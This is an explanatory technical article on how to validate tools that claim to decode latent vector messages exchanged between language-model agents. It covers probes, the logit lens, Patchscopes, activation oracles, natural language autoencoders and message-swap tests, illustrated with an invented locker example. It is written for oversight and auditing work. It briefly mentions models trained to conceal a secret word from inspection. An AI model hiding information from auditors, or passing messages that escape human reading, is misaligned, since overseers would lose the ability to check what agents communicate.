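# How to validate a decoder that claims to read another model's latent messages

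## Agents that exchange vectors, and the tools that claim to read them

A large language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, can work as an agent when given a role, instructions and perhaps some tools. Developers often put several agents on one task. For example, one drafts a plan, another criticises it and a third carries it out. In most of these systems the agents write to each other in ordinary language. Since about 2023 researchers have also built systems in which agents exchange vectors, lists of numbers taken from inside the model, instead of text. The vectors that one agent (the sender) passes to another (the receiver) make up a latent message.

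People can't read a latent message directly. A decoder is any tool that takes such a message, or another vector from inside a model, and outputs something a person can understand. The text it outputs for one message is called a reading. Many decoders are themselves language models, so their readings are fluent even when they are wrong about the message, which is why decoders need to be validated before anyone relies on them.

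### What goes on inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called the token's embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every position in the text, partly by drawing on the vectors at earlier positions, a step called attention. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. When it is the output of a complete layer, it is also called a hidden state. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of latent communication, uses "activation" more broadly, for the output of any component inside a layer, but the narrower sense covers most of what decoders read. A hidden state has 1,024 numbers in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and 4,096 or more in many larger ones.

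After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, feeds that token back in and repeats.

Attention also needs a key and a value vector for each position at each layer. The key governs how strongly later positions attend to this one, and the value is the information they take from it. Recomputing these vectors for every new token would be wasteful, so the software stores them in the key-value cache. A second copy of the model that receives the cache can continue as though it had processed the text itself, so the cache can serve as a message.

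### How a latent message travels

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, built Interlat, a system in which one agent sends another hidden states instead of text. The sender generates a plan for a task, and the software keeps the last-layer hidden state from which the model picks each token, so a 200-token plan yields 200 vectors. The software then inserts these vectors into the receiver's input between two marker tokens, where word embeddings would normally go.

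A last-layer hidden state is very different from a word embedding, so the receiver cannot use it directly. Interlat therefore puts an adapter, a small trained network that rescales and transforms the incoming vectors, between the two agents. Du and colleagues tested the system on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. On familiar kinds of task, the receiver succeeded 70% of the time with the adapter. Without it, the receiver still produced fluent output but succeeded only 4% of the time.

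The receiver is trained to do three things. It must produce the right actions. Its predictions must change when the true message is replaced by one from another task, which discourages it from ignoring the message. And its predictions must stay close to those it would make if it had the sender's plan in words. Training also replaces a varying share of the vectors with embeddings of the plan's words, because learning to use the vectors from scratch proved unstable.

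Du and colleagues then trained a sender to compress its message. Producing an eight-vector message took 0.20 seconds, compared with 9.19 seconds for a full-length one. The receiver succeeded on 66% of familiar tasks with the short message and 62% with no message, so the short message kept about half of the full-length message's benefit.

LatentMAS, the system that Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, put forward, needs no training. Each agent processes the question and its own instructions as usual. Then, instead of picking a token, the software takes the last-layer hidden state h, converts it into something resembling an embedding, and feeds it back as the next input. It repeats this for a fixed number of latent steps, up to 80 in the experiments. The conversion is a single matrix multiplication:

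e = h · Wa, where Wa ≈ Wout⁺ · Win

Win is the table of input embeddings, Wout is the output matrix, and the plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse, the closest equivalent of an inverse for a non-square matrix. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, found that Wa recovers the input embeddings almost exactly in Qwen3-4B, which uses the same matrix for input and output. In Qwen3-8B, which uses separate matrices, the relative error was 0.92.

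After the latent steps, the software copies the sender's key-value cache from every layer and places it in front of the receiver's own. Only the last agent in the chain produces text. The copied cache covers the question and the sender's instructions as well as the latent steps, so a fact that a decoder extracts from a LatentMAS message may have already been in the sender's prompt.

Other channels differ in what they send and how much of it. *StateBridge* (2026) keeps only the final hidden states of the sender's message, for instance the last 64. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), a trained encoder compresses the sender's state into four vectors of 128 numbers each. *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) pools the states of all the agents, uses an autoencoder to extract shared and private "latent thoughts",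 and gives each agent the relevant ones as a prefix. *J-Comm* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) connects models of different sizes. Its messages contain a mixture of token embeddings and a list of 32 token identifiers per step, each with a number attached.

Speed is one of the two main reasons builders give for having agents exchange vectors instead of text. With text, the sender must generate a message token by token, and the receiver must then process it again. Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS ran about four times faster than the same agents exchanging text, with 71% to 84% fewer output tokens and accuracy up to 14.6% higher.

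The other reason is capacity. Picking one token discards the alternatives the model weighed and the probability it gave each. Liu contrasts the roughly 15 bits a token carries with the about 40,000 bits that the raw numbers in a hidden state take up, as do Du and colleagues. This comparison favors the vectors because it sets the information in one token against the storage size of one vector, and it gives little indication of how much of that storage holds anything useful to the receiver. Yang and colleagues found that mean accuracy rose when they kept the agents' prompts and removed only the latent steps. Zhang and Emu (2026) point out in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* that a gain in accuracy does not by itself show that the receiver uses what the message contains.

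When agents exchange vectors instead of text, people can't read the messages and so lose a log they could audit and debug. Du and colleagues list this loss among the limitations of their own system, and decoders are meant to restore that record.

### How the decoders work

Researchers developed the main decoders to study what happens inside a single model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, groups them as methods for understanding intermediate representations. The decoders range from tools that can only choose among a few labels to tools that write whole paragraphs. A decoder that can express more also does more processing of its own to turn the vector into words.

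**Linear probes.** To test whether an activation carries the tense of a verb, a researcher collects activations from many sentences whose tense she knows. She fits a matrix W and an offset b so that softmax(W·h + b) gives a high probability to the correct tense, where h is the activation and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. She then measures accuracy on sentences not used in the fitting. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the technique and found that classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a probe in general as a function g from f_l(x), the output of layer l for input x, to z, the property of interest.

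A probe can only output the labels it was trained on. A probe trained to detect tense will output a tense even when the activation is full of information about train timetables. A probe's success shows that the property is present in a form the probe can extract, but Yang and colleagues note that the receiving model may have no means of using it.

**The logit lens.** This method borrows the model's own output step. It takes a hidden state from somewhere in the middle of the stack and multiplies it by the output matrix, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

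p = softmax(WU · h)

WU is the same output matrix as before, usually called the unembedding matrix in this literature, and p gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The method can work because each layer adds to a running vector instead of replacing it, so middle layers often share a coordinate system with the last one. Results from early layers are often nonsense. A variant, the tuned lens, first replaces h with A·h + b, a correction fitted separately for each layer.

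The lens outputs a ranked list of tokens, and the user has to guess how they fit together. The result should be easier to read for a full-length Interlat message, which consists of the last-layer states from which the sender picked the words of its plan. Applying the sender's output matrix to those states should return roughly the same words. This doesn't apply to the compressed eight-vector version, because the sender never wrote out a plan in words for it.

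**Patching into a prompt.** A language model can explain a word in its prompt, so it may also be able to explain an activation put in that word's place. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for trying this. It runs a model on the source text and saves the activation of interest, then transforms the activation if necessary, for example when it is going into a different model. Next, it runs the receiving model on a second prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", up to a chosen layer. At that layer, it overwrites the vector at X with the saved activation and lets the computation continue.

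This method can show how a model resolves a name across its layers. At the last word of "Alexander the Great", activations from early layers produced descriptions of Great Britain, those from later layers produced the Great Depression, and those from still later layers produced Alexander himself. Patching needed no training data, and it clearly outperformed trained probes on six of twelve tests of factual and commonsense knowledge.

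Ghandeharioun and colleagues also say that the method's weakness is that the computation after the patch can add information. If the activation carries only "France" and the prompt asks for the capital, the explaining model supplies the answer "Paris".

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a close relative at about the same time. Their prompt is a placeholder followed by a request such as "Please repeat the previous message", and the activation replaces the placeholder at an early layer. They too found that the model kept writing after it had run out of content. An activation might yield "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" when it carried only "Mount Everest". To separate the two, they score each word by how much more probable it becomes when the activation is present:

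relevancy = P(word | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

In a test on simple text games, SelfIE had to choose between two possible states of an object. It was right 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well as a probe trained on 100 examples.

**Activation oracles.** Patching relies on a model that never learned to take activations as input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train one to do so. The prompt contains the number of the layer, one placeholder for each activation, and a question in plain English, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the second layer, the software adds the activation v to the vector h already at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

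h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the hidden instructions given to an assistant, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the stretch of text that the activations come from. The last kind needs no human labels because the answers are already in the text.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that conceal information, including a set trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle produced the correct word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that also used the model's internals. An oracle is far more flexible than a probe because it can take any question, but its answers also depend on information in the question. For example, asking whether a sentiment is positive gives the oracle the topic before it processes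 any activations.

**Natural language autoencoders.** All the trained decoders so far need examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove that requirement by training two models together. The verbaliser takes an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor gets only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must have carried enough information to rebuild it. The quantity to minimise is the average squared distance between the two:

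L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the reconstructor's output for description z. The verbaliser is a full copy of the target model, given a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model cut off at the layer the activation came from, followed by a linear map that turns its last vector into the reconstruction.

Two untrained copies produce gibberish, so training starts with summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each text up to the cut. The verbaliser learned to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. Training then continued without the summaries. The verbaliser wrote several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning made the ones that led to better reconstructions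 more likely, while the reconstructor learned by ordinary regression from the descriptions it received.

The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / V

V is the average squared distance between the activations and their overall mean. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the mean would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. For example, if V were 0.50 and L were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the stage with summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

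The training objective does not require z to be readable, let alone true, so the two models could use any code they shared. Training starts from summaries and penalizes drift from ordinary writing, which keeps the descriptions in English, but they do contain false details. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has nonetheless used the method in safety audits before releasing new models, where it revealed problems that the auditors then confirmed by other means.

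### From one model's activations to messages between agents

None of the papers that introduced patching, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders validates its decoder on messages between agents. Their decoders read activations from inside one model as it processed text. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on a single model's activations and applied it to that model or to further-trained versions of it. A natural language autoencoder covers only one layer of one model. Patchscopes can carry an activation into a larger model, but it still reads an activation rather than a message.

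Tools built to read a model's activations will likely have trouble with messages between agents. A key-value cache holds a pair of vectors for every position at every layer, so a tool that takes in one hidden state has no obvious way to accept it. LatentMAS generates its latent steps by feeding hidden states back into the model. Ordinary text never produces this kind of input, so an autoencoder trained on ordinary text has no training on it. The four short vectors exchanged by the diffusion agents come from a trained encoder with its own coordinate system, and they also have the wrong length. In any of these cases, a decoder that writes fluent English will probably still do so even when it misreads the message.

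The existing evidence about the content of real latent messages is much coarser than a sentence. It might show that a message concerns medicine, for example, but not which drug the sender recommended. Du and colleagues plotted Interlat messages along their main directions of variation and found that messages about similar tasks lay close together. *HyLaT* (2026), which presents a system that mixes latent and text messages, made the same kind of plot for five datasets and found clusters by subject area. It also examined which tokens the agents attended to, but noted that attention patterns are not causal explanations. Yang and colleagues trained probes on LatentMAS states. The probes could recover the general domain of the question, but finer distinctions within a domain faded as the latent steps accumulated.

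### The locker example

An invented case makes the problem concrete. All its figures are illustrative.

A delivery company runs two agents. The dispatcher (the sender) can see a record showing which of four equally likely lockers holds a parcel. The courier (the receiver) has to pick the locker to open but can't see the record. The locker number is therefore sender-private information, meaning the sender has it and the receiver can get it only through the message. For each parcel, the dispatcher sends the courier 16 vectors, which is more than Interlat's shortest messages contain and fewer than *StateBridge* sends.

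The company buys a decoder to learn what the agents are telling each other. The decoder takes in the 16 vectors and prints a sentence such as "The parcel is in locker 3, it is fragile, the customer is waiting." The vendor has tested it on 400 messages, and the locker in the decoder's sentence matched the locker in the dispatcher's record in 328 of them, or 82%.

Guessing at random would have produced about 100 matches, so the decoder is clearly not just guessing. But the vendor scored only the locker number, though the sentence also describes the parcel and the customer. The test compared the decoder's output with the dispatcher's record, and nobody checked which locker the courier opened. The company wants readings it can trust when the record is missing or the agents are doing something nobody planned; it can already look up locker numbers in its own records. How far does the 82% justify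 trusting the decoder in those situations?

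## State exactly what the decoder is claimed to show

Whether 82% is good enough depends on what the vendor means by saying that the decoder reads the dispatcher's messages. It could mean any of four things:

1. Recovery: it is possible to work out the content from the message.
2. Faithfulness: the reading reflects what this particular message encodes, and not what the decoder would have guessed anyway.
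3. Use: the receiver acts on that content.
4. Completeness: the reading leaves out nothing that matters.

Recovery and use are facts about the agents and don't depend on whether a decoder exists. Faithfulness and completeness concern the text the decoder prints. The company wants all four, and each needs its own evidence.

### Passing one level and failing the next

The vendor's test bears mainly on recovery. Identifying the right one of four equally likely lockers takes two bits of information. If the decoder's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong lockers, an accuracy of 82% means that its answers carry about 1.03 of those two bits. Processing a message can't add information about the locker, so the message must carry at least as much, provided the decoder had no other source of information about the locker.

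Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, offer a vocabulary for claims of this kind about the brain. Two of their measures carry over directly:

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

Here s is the content of interest, r is the response that might carry it, I is the information they share, and H is the total uncertainty about one of them. The message's sensitivity to the locker number is at least 1.03 / 2, or about 0.52. Its specificity is probably very low, because 16 vectors can vary in far more ways than two bits can describe. The remaining variation could be noise or further content, and we can't tell which from a score for locker numbers.

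If 70% of the company's parcels are fragile and the decoder has learned this from delivery notes in its training data, it could print "fragile" every time and be right 70% of the time. Even if a separate probe showed that the vectors contain the parcel's fragility, so that recovery holds, the decoder's "fragile" would still be a guess. The sentence "The parcel is in locker 3, it is fragile" would then combine a number taken from the message with a guess based on the training data, and readers couldn't tell from the wording which was which.

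A decoder can read messages faithfully even if the receiver doesn't use them. If the courier opened locker 1 every time, whatever the dispatcher sent, it would find a quarter of the parcels, and the decoder would still score 82% on messages that had no effect on the courier.

Finally, even if the courier follows the locker number and every word of the reading is correct, the decoder could omit an instruction in the message to leave the parcel without a signature. The company would have no false statement to catch. Anyone who claims that a reading is complete also has to define which content matters. For the locker company, a sensible definition is anything in the message that would change what the courier does.

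### Information that is present and information that the system uses

Neuroscientists have a long-running dispute about the step from recovery to use. In a typical experiment, researchers scan people's brains while they look at pictures and train a classifier to tell from the scans which picture a person was seeing. When it succeeds, the researchers often conclude that the scanned region represents the pictures. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. By a representation they mean an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of the information it carries. They reconstruct the case for the dictum roughly as follows:

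1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart from brain activity, the activity contains information about them.
2. If the brain encodes something in a pattern of activity, there must be some way to decode it.
3. A state represents something when it carries information about it in a format that the rest of the system can use.
4. A linear classifier, the same kind of tool as a linear probe, combines its inputs much as neurons do when they read out other neurons.
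5. So if a linear classifier can decode something, the brain can probably use it, and the activity probably represents it.

Ritchie and colleagues mainly criticize the comparison between classifiers and neurons. A linear classifier may be as simple as a neuron's readout and still use any difference in the data that separates the conditions, including differences the brain ignores. They call such classifiers "informationally greedy".

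Their best evidence comes from well-understood parts of the visual system. Classifiers can decode the orientation of a striped pattern from scans of the primary visual cortex, where cells do encode orientation. But each point in the scan averages over a cube more than 2 mm wide, which is too coarse to resolve the columns of cells that encode orientation. The classifier may instead be using uneven sampling of the columns, biases in how the region maps the visual field, or activity caused by the pattern's edges. Most cells in area V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. Yet Seymour and colleagues (2009) decoded motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and only 65% from V5/MT+.

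The motion result also counts against relying on decoding only in the regions where it works best. Poor decoding doesn't show that information is absent, either. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) could not decode the identity of a face from scans of certain regions in macaques, although recordings from single cells showed that those regions encode it strongly. The absence of a topic from a decoder's output is therefore weak evidence that the message doesn't contain it, which makes claims that the output is complete harder to support.

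A better defence ties decoding to behaviour. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) had people judge shapes and found decodable information about shape category in two brain areas. Only one of them, the lateral occipital cortex, carried stronger information when people answered correctly, which suggests that its information guided their answers. Ritchie and colleagues consider this valuable evidence but not enough, since a region can carry information that the brain doesn't use there but that correlates with what it does use. They put more trust in a model that predicts behaviour from the structure of the activity. For instance, people categorise a picture faster when the activity it evokes lies further from the boundary between two categories.

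Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends talk of representational content by restricting it to what the system itself can decode. This follows de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), who distinguished in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* between treating the experimenter as the receiver of a signal and treating the rest of the cortex as the receiver. Heemskerk's main example is Chang and Tsao (2017), who used the activity of about 200 cells to reconstruct the faces that macaques were looking at. Even in this case, Heemskerk says, further testing is needed to establish whether the brain itself retrieves the same information. Robinson, Quek and Carlson (2023) argue more modestly that decoding "still has its place for now", particularly for stimuli such as objects that don't vary along any obvious scale.

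The defenders who answer the objection most fully ask for more than decoding, so Ritchie and colleagues seem to be right on the narrow point. Their argument is stronger for language-model decoders. Even researchers who trust linear classifiers warn against drawing the same conclusion from non-linear ones, which can extract information that the brain cannot use, and a language model is a very powerful non-linear decoder. It may help a little that the receiver is also a language model, since a decoder built from a copy of it should resemble it more closely than a linear classifier resembles a brain. But training the copy to describe vectors can also teach it to pick up details that the original ignores.

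Decoding can also mislead about how the content is stored. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* shows in a simulation that a decoder based on the decimal features of numbers can succeed on a system that stores them in binary. The locker decoder might likewise print "locker 3" when the vectors encode a row and a column.

An intervention would establish use. Pohl and colleagues write that "Use implies causality", and cite experiments in which stimulating neurons tuned to one direction of motion pushed a monkey's reports towards that direction. Agents are much easier to experiment on than monkeys, because a developer can swap or edit a message and leave everything else unchanged.

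### Signalling and listening

Researchers who train agents to invent their own signals ran into the same gap. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, gave the two halves names. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or what it does. An agent shows positive listening if at least one message m from another agent changes its behaviour:

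‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0

Here π(o, m) is the agent's behaviour when it observes o and receives message m, 0 is a blank message of all zeros, and the bars denote the distance between the two behaviours.

Agents can learn to signal even when no other agent listens. Lowe and colleagues trained agents whose messages predicted their own next move but had no effect on the other player. Most of the measures they found in use at the time would have missed this lack of effect. Researchers commonly looked at which messages an agent sent in which situations, which tests only signalling, as does the locker vendor's test.

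Positive signalling corresponds closely to recovery. Positive listening is weaker than use, because any change in behaviour satisfies it. If the courier stays at the depot when it receives a blank message and opens locker 1 when it receives anything else, it is listening by this definition, even though the locker number in the message does not affect what it does. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand" and adds a stricter version. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) loosens the definition further, counting even an agent that processes a message and then disregards it. A vendor who says that the receiver "listens" therefore has to say in which sense. Zhang and Emu, who adapt these ideas to latent messages, separate the effect of receiving any message from the effect of receiving the message made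 for that case. Only the second effect is relevant to use as defined here.

### What a correct translation would be

Faithfulness is easier to judge for the locker number, because there is a right answer about which locker holds the parcel, but it is unclear what the right English sentence for 16 vectors would be. Translators between human languages can learn from texts that exist in both, but no such texts exist for vectors. A person and an agent in the same situation might also choose to communicate different things.

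In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied agents that play cooperative games by exchanging vectors. They proposed that a vector and a phrase mean the same thing if they induce the same beliefs about the world in a listener. They used an example to reject the alternative of defining meaning by the listener's actions. One language has a name for every shape, and another has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of the shape the speaker has in mind. In this game, the hexagon has many sides and is large, another many-sided shape is small, and the only shape with few sides is large. Translating "hexagon" as "few" guarantees the right lever but gives the listener a false belief. "Many" may lead to the wrong lever, but it is true, so it is the translation that someone trying to understand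 the agents needs.

To make this precise, let x_a be what the speaker sees, x_b what the listener sees, and z a message. The listener's belief after receiving z comes from Bayes' rule:

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) · p(x_a, x_b) / Σ p(z | x′) · p(x′, x_b)

The sum runs over everything the speaker might have seen. The mismatch between a vector z and a phrase z′ is the average distance between the beliefs they induce, taken over the situations in which they are likely to occur:

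q(z, z′) = E[ D_KL( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) ) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p · log(p / p′), which is zero when the two beliefs are identical and grows as they diverge. The best translation of z is the phrase with the smallest q.

In the locker example, suppose the dispatcher sends vectors of a certain type for 12% of the parcels in locker 1, 6% of those in locker 2, and 1% of those in each of lockers 3 and 4. These figures are again illustrative. The lockers are equally likely and the courier sees nothing relevant, so Bayes' rule gives beliefs of 0.60, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05 for lockers 1 to 4. The table compares three phrases, using natural logarithms.

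| Phrase | Belief it induces about lockers 1 to 4 | Mismatch q |
|---|---|---|
| "Locker 1" | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.89 |
| "Locker 1 or 2" | 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.14 |
| "One of the four lockers" | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.42 |

"Locker 1 or 2" is the best translation. "Locker 1" would be more useful for the delivery, because it sends the courier to the most likely locker, but it hides the dispatcher's doubt. As a translation, it is even worse than the phrase that gives no information. It would still score well on the vendor's test whenever the parcel was in locker 1.

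Andreas and colleagues also proved that if q is at most D and rewards run from 0 to 1, a rational listener who gets a belief-based translation loses at most √(2D) in expected reward compared with one who understands the original. For "locker 1 or 2" this limit is 0.52, which is loose, since a courier who guessed locker 2 would lose 0.30.

In practice, the translations were far from perfect. In a driving game, a simulated human used the translated messages to pick which of two situations the agent had been in. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for randomly chosen translations and 77% for messages written by people.

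The formula assumes an ideal listener whose beliefs come from how the sender produces messages. A phrase can therefore match a vector perfectly even if the real listener, the courier, ignores both. The criterion sets a standard for faithfulness, but meeting it is not evidence that the courier uses the message.

A more serious objection is that some messages may have no short equivalent in English. Andreas and colleagues chose translations from a fixed list of phrases, but even the smallest q on a list can be large, so a decoder that always prints the nearest phrase will sometimes print a bad translation without warning. A short sentence also can't preserve all the weighted alternatives that a hidden state can hold. However, Zhang and Emu point to results in which compressed key-value caches matched or outperformed full ones on several benchmarks. Much of a latent message may therefore be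 dispensable, although even a compressed cache may hold more than a sentence can express.

Longer readings answer part of the objection. In the example, "Probably locker 1, perhaps 2, with odds of two to one" would bring q close to zero. Longer readings don't help when the agents draw distinctions that people have no words for or didn't think to look for. To calculate q, someone must first list the situations the message could be about. If that list contains only the four lockers, a reading could score a perfect zero and still omit the instruction about the signature.

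## Check that the receiver uses the message

Before the company uses its decoder to find out why a parcel went missing, it needs separate evidence that the courier acts on the dispatcher's messages.

The same need arises with LatentMAS because the prompt for its last agent describes the latent information as possibly irrelevant and includes the instruction "Ignore it if it is not helpful". Zou and colleagues also provide a "debug mode" in which each agent writes a text response from the same prompt and incoming cache that it uses for its latent steps. People can read the text to inspect what the agents pass on, but the next agent gets only the latent version. To validate this mode, they labelled 100 of the texts that Qwen3-14B wrote for GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases with a correct final answer and contained an error in 18 of the 20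 cases with a wrong one.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because on an easy problem the debug text and the final answer will probably both be right, and so match, even if the last agent makes no use of the messages. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, gave a Qwen3-14B receiver LatentMAS messages about the wrong GSM8K problems. It answered 94.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.6% when it got the right messages. They used a single sender, whereas debug mode inspects a longer chain of agents, so the results may not carry over exactly.

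### Replace the message and keep everything else the same

You can test whether the receiver uses the message by running it twice on the same task, once with the original message and once with a different one, while keeping the prompt, weights and sampling settings the same. The swap happens after the sender finishes the message and before the receiver takes it in. It must replace everything that passes between the agents. In LatentMAS, for example, this means replacing the sender's cached prompt as well as the latent steps.

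There are five common replacements, and each comparison with the true message answers a different question.

| Replacement | What it means if the receiver does worse |
|---|---|
| No message | Having some message helps |
| Zeros in the same shape | The numbers in the message help, or the zeros disrupt the receiver |
| Random numbers with the same mean and spread | The replacement reaches the receiver's computation |
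| An other-example message, which the same sender made for a different test case | Having the message for this particular case helps |
| A message the receiver generated itself | A separate sender adds something |

The other-example message is the decisive control for testing whether the receiver uses the message. Three couriers illustrate this, again with made-up figures. Courier A opens the locker given in the message 90% of the time, errs evenly across the other three lockers, and guesses if it gets no message. Courier B opens locker 1 whenever a message arrives and otherwise waits at the depot. Courier C always opens locker 1. The other-example messages come from parcels in a different locker.

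| Courier | True message | No message | Other-example message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 25% | 3% |
| B | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| C | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Only the test with messages from other examples shows that Courier B doesn't use the locker number. B finds 25 percentage points more parcels with messages than without, so comparing just those two conditions would make it look as though B uses the number.

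If performance drops when the message is replaced with zeros or random numbers, the receiver may also just be failing to cope with strange input, since no sender would normally produce such messages. Messages from other cases avoid this problem because they are ordinary messages. If the tester shuffles the messages from a whole test set so that no case gets its own, the receiver gets exactly the same set of messages with and without shuffling. Any difference in average performance must then come from which message goes with which case, apart from random variation in the receiver's output.

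The swapped messages should come from the same kind of task and have about the same length. Du and colleagues used a looser version of this control for Interlat, swapping in messages from a different household task, which may differ in more than their content. The receiver succeeded 70.5% of the time with the right message, 61.4% with a swapped one, and 62.1% with none. When they removed the part of Interlat's training that discourages the receiver from ignoring messages, the success rate fell to 58.8%, so builders can't assume that a receiver will learn to use a channel it is given.

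Requiring the swapped message to name a different locker makes the test sharper, but it also misleads the courier. This is why courier A does worse with the wrong message than with none. The agents in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* also did worse, answering 46.8% of science questions correctly with wrong messages and 72.6% without messages. To find out how well a receiver does when it only lacks the information, the tester needs a well-formed message whose content is irrelevant to the answer.

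### Separate the effect of any message from the effect of the right one

Zhang and Emu turned these comparisons into five measures and applied them to LatentMAS:

- Positive signalling: PS = I(M; X)
- Positive listening: PL = average D(P_current, P_none)
- Causal influence of communication: CIC = average D(P_current, P_other)
- Content-attributable gain: CAG = U_current − U_other
- Self-substitution gap: SSG = U_current − U_self

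M is the message, and X is a fact about the sender, here whether its answer was correct. P is the receiver's probability distribution over the next token, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. U is accuracy. The subscripts stand for the current example's message, no message, a message from another example and a self-generated message.

PS and PL are versions of the signalling and listening measures described earlier. CIC, like PL, concerns the receiver's predictions, while CAG and SSG show whether its answers get better. The total effect of adding messages then splits exactly into two parts:

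U_current − U_none = (U_other − U_none) + CAG

The term in brackets is the effect of having any message, even one about the wrong problem. Zhang and Emu calculated both parts for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). For each problem, they averaged the results from four messages of similar length taken from other problems. The table gives the effects in rounded percentage points.

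| Benchmark and model | Total effect | Effect of a wrong-problem message | Added effect of the right message (CAG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

On GSM8K, the 4B system was almost as accurate with messages as without them because two effects nearly cancelled. Getting any message lowered the receiver's accuracy by about six points, and getting the right one recovered about five of those points. On MATH-500, messages made the 4B system much more accurate, but more than half of the gain remained when the messages were about the wrong problems. A decoder's reading of the right message couldn't explain that part of the gain.

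The samples are small. The 4B result on MATH-500 comes from one run on 60 problems, so 15 points is nine problems. The 95% confidence interval for the 6.67 points runs from 0.42 to 12.50. The 8B model was tested on 40 problems, and its interval for CAG includes zero. The 4B result on GSM8K is better supported, with three runs on 100 problems and intervals that exclude zero for both parts.

On GSM8K, the 4B receiver scored 2 points higher with messages it generated itself than with the sender's, although the interval for the difference includes zero. The receiver may therefore have been using content that it could have worked out itself. A decoder's reading of such a message could correctly describe what influenced the receiver but still mislead people who assumed the receiver could have got that information only from the sender.

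Changes in predictions were also a poor guide to changes in accuracy. In some MATH-500 runs, messages improved accuracy while barely shifting the probabilities for the receiver's first token. On GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, large shifts sometimes brought no improvement. The tester should therefore measure the behaviour that the readings are supposed to explain, such as which locker the courier opens.

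### Give the sender something the receiver needs

In all these benchmarks, the receiver is given the question and can often answer it alone. If swapping the messages makes no difference, the channel may carry nothing useful, or the receiver may not need what it carries. To tell these two cases apart, Cheng and colleagues built a task that the receiver can't solve without the message.

The sender sees a registry of four lines, each pairing a name with a code word. Both are random seven-letter strings, such as "invyqqz" and "zevrlel". The receiver sees only a code word and has to choose the matching name from four options, A to D. The software generates a new registry for each case, so the model can't have learned the answer in training.

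Cheng and colleagues ran 500 cases three times using unmodified LatentMAS with Qwen3-8B. The receiver answered every question correctly when given the true message. When given a message about an irrelevant registry in the same format, it scored 23% to 25%, about what guessing would give. When given a message from another case, it scored only 11% to 12%. It was evidently following the wrong message, because about 64% of its answers were the letter that would have been right for that other case, compared with 21% to 23% when it was given the irrelevant registry message.

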